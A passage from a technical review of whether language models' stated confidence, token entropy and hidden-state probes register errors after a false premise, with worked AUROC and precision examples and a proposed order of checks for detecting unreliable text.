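The format may also have made the stated confidence flatter. By the fifth step, the text already contains eight confidence percentages, most of them probably above 90%. Since models tend to copy what is in the context, they might write 95% again even if their hidden states had changed.

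However, copying can't be the whole explanation, because stated confidence can fail to respond even when the text contains no earlier figures. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) cut off the reasoning of two models that process images and text just before the model expressed a hesitation, and again after the sentence that followed. Confidence differed between the two points by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for one model and 49.0% for the other, and neither model's confidence fell systematically.

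There is better evidence that other signals contain information that the stated figures miss. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, compared several ways of detecting errors in the work of a fine-tuned Llama model with 11 billion parameters:

| Signal at each step | School mathematics, AUROC | Questions in a conversation, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.546 | 0.624 |
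| Separate grader built on the same base model | 0.676 | 0.613 |
| Predictor trained on hidden states | 0.750 | 0.919 |

The separate grader is close to a control that Theron recommends but didn't run, in which a model judges its own steps in a new session. In mathematics, the grader did better than stated confidence, which suggests that asking a model for a figure while it is generating the solution causes some of the problem. But the grader had no advantage in conversations. The comparison with hidden states is somewhat unfair, because the hidden-state predictor learned from labelled errors while the other two methods relied on prompts. The predictor may also have learned which problems were difficult.

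*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to check its own answers to trivia questions. The model endorsed 68% of its wrong answers. A probe on its hidden states predicted which errors it would catch and which it would miss, with an AUROC of 0.892. The probe also predicted the model's verdicts better than its stated confidence did, though adding stated confidence to token probabilities did improve predictions of the verdict.

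Training can also make stated confidence more informative. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model stated low confidence for most of its errors after training, and the paper argues that the underlying signal was already present in the pretrained model. Theron's models had no such training, so their flat figures may reflect how they report confidence more than what their hidden states contain.

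### Errors that someone else supplies

The errors Theron studied were the models' own, and models may react differently to a falsehood from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models would correct the same error when it appeared in their own output and when it came from an external source. On its three main test sets, average accuracy was 91.0%, 88.1% and 62.0% when the error was external, and about 50%, 18% and 20% (calculated from the reported relative gains) when it was in the model's own output. Adding the word "Wait" after an error in the model's own output raised accuracy to 95.7%, 79.6% and 50.4%.

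A user's false premise about the Eiffel Tower might therefore be easier for a model to challenge than a false sentence in its own reply. So experimenters could get different results depending on whether they put the false premise in the user's turn or the model's.

Stated confidence would not necessarily react more strongly to a supplied falsehood. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), models abandoned correct answers after repeated assertions, but their average stated confidence changed by no more than 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1 between the first and second answers. In the condition where GPT-5.6 Luna did so most clearly, with an adjusted rate of 61.3 percentage points, its average confidence rose by 0.033. This test is closer to supplying a false premise than Theron's is, but it measures confidence only twice and includes no continuation after the second answer.

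The AI judge's accuracy is a smaller concern. On a benchmark with known errors, it found the exact step where the error occurred in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and was within one step in 94. Theron also checked 30 of the experiment's solutions by hand and agreed with the judge on 28. If confidence fell by 20 points at each error, and the judge located 85% of errors correctly, the measured average fall should still have been about 17 points, but the largest was 1.0.

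### Confidence over longer tasks

Stated confidence sometimes falls during a task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, followed three stronger models through 100 coding tasks. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each attempt, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5.

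The agents became more doubtful as the work went on, whether or not it was going wrong, so these curves alone don't show uncertainty building up because of an error. The estimates fell about equally in successful and failed attempts, and the two averages stayed within 5 percentage points of each other throughout. For Claude, the fall was slightly larger in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points).

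The direction of the change also depends on the setup. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked ten models for their confidence after every tool call on a different set of coding tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they failed, so their confidence separated successes from failures better at first. Later it separated them less well than at the start.

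The strongest disagreement with Theron comes from *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They asked five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to state their confidence at every step of long research tasks, most of them web searches. Halfway through, stated confidence predicted failure with an average AUROC of at most 0.60, compared with 0.85 at the final step. Final confidence was 15 points higher than in the first 70% of the attempt when the answer was right, and 6 points lower when it was wrong.

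The confidence gap between right and wrong attempts widened by about 21 points, but the AUROC rose sharply only at the very end. Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents switching lines of search, which makes their earlier confidence irrelevant to the final answer. After the last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from below 0.15 to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps.

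Model size may explain part of the difference from Theron's results, but the agents also received new evidence from outside. A web page can confirm or rule out a candidate answer, which justifies a change in confidence. A model that continues a story about the Roman tower has only the premise and its own text as input, and neither provides comparable grounds for revising a stated figure.

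## What this means for detecting unreliable text

A detector of unreliable text has to combine uncertainty readings from many tokens into one score. If uncertainty accumulates after a false premise, late readings are the most useful. If uncertainty rises and then stays higher by a constant amount, an average over the text works. If the model accepts the premise and its uncertainty fades, the detector has to use readings near the premise or check the premise itself.

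### Matching the detector to the pattern

The invented entropy gaps from the five-sentence example show how much this choice matters. Suppose that whole texts differ in entropy for reasons unrelated to truth, with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, and that each sentence adds independent noise of 0.2 bits. If both kinds of noise are normally distributed, a detector that averages m sentences with an average gap of G has

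AUROC = Φ(G / √(2 × (0.3² + 0.2²/m))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Pattern | Gap, first to fifth sentence | First sentence only | Average of all five | Fifth sentence only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accumulation | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Constant offset | 0.3 throughout | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Absorption | 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The average does equally well in every row, so it is a sensible default for a short text when the pattern is unknown. It can fail in a longer text. If the absorbed gap is zero from the sixth sentence to the twentieth, the average over all twenty has an AUROC of only 0.57, while the first sentence alone still gives 0.84.

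If uncertainty accumulates, a late reading probably has some advantage over an average across sentences, because topic and style persist through a real text and averaging doesn't cancel the noise they add. If all the noise were independent from sentence to sentence, the average would reach 0.91 and beat the reading at the fifth sentence.

A monitor that relies on late readings might also lose accuracy. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a reasoning step introduced an error. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the reasoning to 0.82 in the last. However, the probes were detecting new errors, not the lasting effects of an earlier one.

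Lu and colleagues also trained a score for whether the reasoning so far had gone wrong. In their example plots, the score rose quickly after an error and fell only after several corrective steps. The training labels marked the reasoning as wrong for as long as the error stood, so the score would tend to stay high even if the model had become certain again. The score is therefore useful for monitoring but provides almost no evidence about whether the model's uncertainty builds up.

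A detector also needs a different threshold at each position. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that the average log-probability of tokens rises steadily from the start of a response to its end, although the averages at later positions come only from long responses. A fixed threshold on surprisal would then raise fewer alarms late in the text, whether or not the text was true.

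### Why totals mainly flag long answers

An answer of 20 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.5 bits per token totals 10 bits, while an answer of 100 tokens averaging 0.2 bits totals 20 bits. A detector based on totals would flag the second answer, even though the model was more certain of its tokens on average.

Dividing by length doesn't fully solve this. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured several scores on translations, summaries and mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B. The total rose with length, as expected, but mean token entropy and perplexity (a per-token version of surprisal) fell. Translation quality barely depended on length, so the trend was misleading there. In mathematics, longer solutions were less often right, so length gave some information about correctness.

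Their correction fits a straight line to the scores,

û(y) = α|y| + β,

where |y| is the length of the output y, and subtracts the fitted value from each score. Suppose the line predicts a mean entropy of 0.40 bits for 100 tokens and 0.20 bits for 200. A 200-token answer that scores 0.30 is then 0.10 above its expected value, while a 100-token answer that scores 0.35 is 0.05 below. The raw scores would have put them in the opposite order. For tasks in which quality really changes with length, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line to quality and keep that part of the trend.

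Total uncertainty has sometimes looked like a better detector of errors in published tests than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that some automatic marking methods, such as counting words shared with a reference answer, favour short answers. Under these methods, answer length alone was a competitive detector of errors. Length ranked last when a language model judged whether the answers were right.

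### Mean, peak and largest jump

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REWIND*, compared ways of combining token entropy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They sampled 20 solutions to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used each score to separate wrong solutions from right ones:

| Score for the whole solution | Average, right (nats) | Average, wrong (nats) | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
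| Highest token entropy | 3.147 | 3.787 | 0.677 |
| Largest rise between neighbouring tokens | 1.912 | 2.655 | 0.724 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.177 | 0.371 | 0.746 |

Peak entropy does worst at identifying wrong solutions, perhaps because entropy also peaks in right ones, as in Grünefeld and colleagues' dice problem. Of the 463 problems with both right and wrong solutions, 88% had higher mean entropy in the wrong ones, so the mean's success isn't just due to hard problems. This supports using the mean, but a higher average doesn't show that uncertainty is higher by a constant amount throughout a solution.

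The model's wrong solutions had high entropy on problems it usually solved, but lower entropy on problems it rarely solved. Ding and colleagues then used entropy to choose where to restart a solution, and inspected the failures that remained. In about a third of these failures, or 7.6% of all problems, the model was confidently wrong without any clear spike in entropy.

Different scores worked best for detecting errors and for locating them. Restarting from the largest rise just before the peak gave 77.6% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for restarting at the peak. The mean can't locate an error because it doesn't correspond to a particular position in the text.

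*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion using hidden states. Its detector learns a set of features and takes the maximum or the mean of each feature over the tokens in a response. The maximum did better in all twelve tests on short answers and all six on long factual answers. On Mistral-Nemo's long answers, which were limited to 1,024 tokens, the maximum reached an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.728 for the mean.

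Their explanation is that averaging dilutes a brief signal. If a feature has a value of 1 at one token and 0 at 999 others, its mean is 0.001 but its maximum is 1. Using the maximum should help under absorption, because it preserves a brief reaction near the premise without anyone having to locate the premise.

The two studies probably got different results because one combined raw entropy values and the other combined learned features. Raw entropy rises wherever there are several good ways to continue, so its maximum often has nothing to do with an error. Training can produce features that ignore such places. When Fujikawa and Sato used raw hidden states instead of learned features, taking the maximum did worse than taking the mean in nine of the twelve tests on short answers. The long-answer results are less certain than the short-answer ones. At the 1,024-token limit, two of the three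 models had only 69 and 35 hallucinated answers for training, and GPT-5 mini judged every long answer from its own knowledge.

A detector can also learn from the whole sequence in order. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, describe each token by its entropy and by two measures of how much its hidden state varies between layers. One of these is

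c = 1 − ‖average of the layer vectors, each scaled to length 1‖.

The value of c is 0 when all the layer vectors point the same way and 0.29 for two vectors at right angles. A small transformer takes these values in order as input, along with a compressed version of the hidden states. Its average AUROC was 0.795, compared with 0.764 for the best existing method.

In principle, such a detector could learn any of the patterns from examples, so nobody would have to choose a position in advance. But it isn't clear that order explains the gain. A recurrent network, which also reads tokens in order, scored 0.738 on one model, compared with 0.781 for the transformer. The comparison didn't include a version that received the same values in shuffled order.

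None of these studies compares continuations of false premises with continuations of matched true ones. They show which combinations detect ordinary errors and hallucinations, but the ranking could change for text that builds on a false premise.

### When every token looks certain

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers in 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and dataset. In one example, a model answered D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five more samples gave D, A, B, D and C, which have a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits.

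These figures are hard to reconcile. If the model assigned nearly all the probability to each token of its answer, sampling again from the same prompt should have given D almost every time. Even if the 1.92 bits were spread over 120 tokens, about the longest response reported, the mean would be 0.016 bits, not 0.000. The two measurements may have used different prompts or settings. So the study is weak evidence that resampling finds uncertainty that token entropy misses. Its accuracy figures are also noisy because it used only 20 to 50 questions per combination.

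Mean entropy can miss uncertainty concentrated at one word in a long text. If a model is evenly split between two options at one decisive token and certain of the other 499, the mean is 0.002 bits per token, yet its samples will split evenly between two conclusions.

Resampling still misses errors that the model repeats in every sample, as Gemma3-1B often did.

### Moving a probe to new kinds of text

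Trained detectors also can't be trained on every kind of false premise users might supply. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answers were right on seven datasets of general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between similar datasets, such as two sets of trivia questions, but mostly failed to transfer between dissimilar ones. Training on six datasets didn't make a probe work well on the seventh.

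The title somewhat overstates how close the probe directions are to perpendicular. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, which only means that the angle between them was more than 60 degrees. The similarity of two directions also explained only about 35% of the variation in how much accuracy a probe lost on another dataset, so the evidence that probes fail to transfer is stronger than the evidence for why they fail.

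*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes trained on a different task were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially in long texts. But a new probe trained on the same texts could separate them, so the information was still present. This is a reason for cautious optimism about detection.

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of feature under the same conditions. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, few features did better than raw hidden states and attention patterns, and 128 to 256 labelled examples were usually enough. On other datasets, compressed features such as the variation between layers lost less performance, and more complex probes generally did worse than linear ones.

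Features that measure variation between layers hold up better on new datasets than hidden-state features do, but they still don't work well. In the group's earlier study of ordered sequences, moving to new datasets lowered their AUROC by 12 points, to 0.61. The AUROC of hidden-state features fell by 22 points, to 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

*From Signals to Transfer* also applied probes trained on short questions to single claims in long texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. Of these tests, this one is the closest to monitoring open-ended writing. The probes still had some predictive power, but it was modest, and several combinations of feature and subject came close to chance. In Gemma and Llama models, methods that needed no training were often as good or better. A probe trained on trivia is therefore a reasonable starting point for detecting text built on false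 premises, but it needs to be tested on such text before anyone relies on it.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 5% of passages are bad, and that a detector flags 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 passages, 50 are bad and 950 are good. The detector flags 40 bad passages and 95 good ones, so only 40 of the 135 flagged passages, or about 30%, are bad. Being flagged multiplies the odds that a passage is bad by 0.8/0.1 = 8, from 1:19 to 8:19.

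The detector is good enough to decide which passages to check. A reviewer who reads the 135 flagged passages finds one bad passage for every 3.4 read, compared with one for every 20 when reading at random. The detector missed 10 bad passages, so a passage it doesn't flag can still be bad.

The detector isn't good enough for automatic correction, which would alter more than two good passages for every bad one. Its 30% precision is also below the break-even precision of all four of Theron's models when they weren't told to re-examine their work. To be right in 80% of its alarms while catching 80% of bad passages, the detector could flag only about 1% of good ones.

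Most of the detectors discussed here are considerably worse than the one in this example. Catching 80% of bad text while flagging 10% of good text corresponds to an AUROC of 0.93, if scores for both follow normal distributions with equal spread. Mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.746 in the *REWIND* test. Under the same assumptions, a detector with that AUROC that flags 10% of good passages catches only about 36% of bad ones. If 5% of passages are bad, 16% of its alarms are correct. The ordered-sequence detector of Srey and colleagues had to flag 57% of right answers to catch 95% of wrong ones, so at the same 5% rate, 8% of its alarms would be correct.

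Automatic revision can still help when errors are common. Compared with a method that restarted solutions at random points, *REWIND* repaired 46 wrong answers and spoiled 21 right ones per run on MATH500, on average. The random-restart method got about 137 of the 500 problems wrong, so *REWIND* repaired about 34% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 6% of the right ones. If the same rates applied to 1,000 answers of which 50 were wrong, revision would repair about 17 and spoil about 55. The rates would probably differ on easier questions, but a method that helps on hard problems could still do harm there.

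A second check can make an alarm much more reliable. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, the odds that a passage is bad rise to 64 to 19, or a 77% chance, when both checks flag it. Two scores computed from the same hidden states are unlikely to be independent, so asking a separate question is more likely to add new information.

### A practical order of checks

The easiest check is to test the premise before generating any text. If a request places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a program can extract that claim and either query the model for the tower's location in a separate session or look it up. The text about Rome can't affect the model's answer because it doesn't exist yet. If the answer is Paris, the program can prompt the user to say whether the premise is fiction or a mistake. Looking up the answer is safer for important facts, because a model that has learned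 a falsehood will repeat it.

If generation goes ahead, a monitor should next measure uncertainty at the first claim that depends on the premise, such as the sentence that names the river. This should still work under absorption, and under a constant offset it works only slightly worse than averaging over the text. Under accumulation it might miss the problem, so the monitor should keep measuring past that claim if resources allow. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) includes a suitable score, the highest token entropy within a short span, which avoids diluting the signal over the whole text or picking up unrelated peaks elsewhere.

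Flagged claims can then go back to the model as questions in a fresh context. Sampling several continuations of the existing text isn't enough, because they may all repeat the same falsehood, as happened with the biographies that Fan and colleagues examined. The question must also leave out the premise. For example, it could be "Which river flows past the Eiffel Tower?", but adding "in Rome" would reintroduce the premise. Zhang and colleagues found that models often reject their own false claims when asked about them separately, so this check can catch errors stated confidently in the original text.

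The choice of model to check a flagged claim also matters. When Mudgal took questions that a 360-million-parameter model was uncertain about and sent them to a larger model, accuracy rose by an average of 26 percentage points with a strong model from another family, but by only 3 with a larger version of the same model. The samples were small, but the difference suggests that flagged claims should go to the best available checker.

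The last check is to replace the false premise with the true one and compare the readings at the same claim. This takes a second run and requires knowing the true premise, in which case a program could correct the text instead. The check is therefore mainly useful for setting up the detector, using pairs of premises whose truth is known. If the detector raises as many alarms after "Paris" as after "Rome", it is responding to the topic, the length or the position of the claim, and its threshold needs to change before the detector is used on text whose premises have not been verified.
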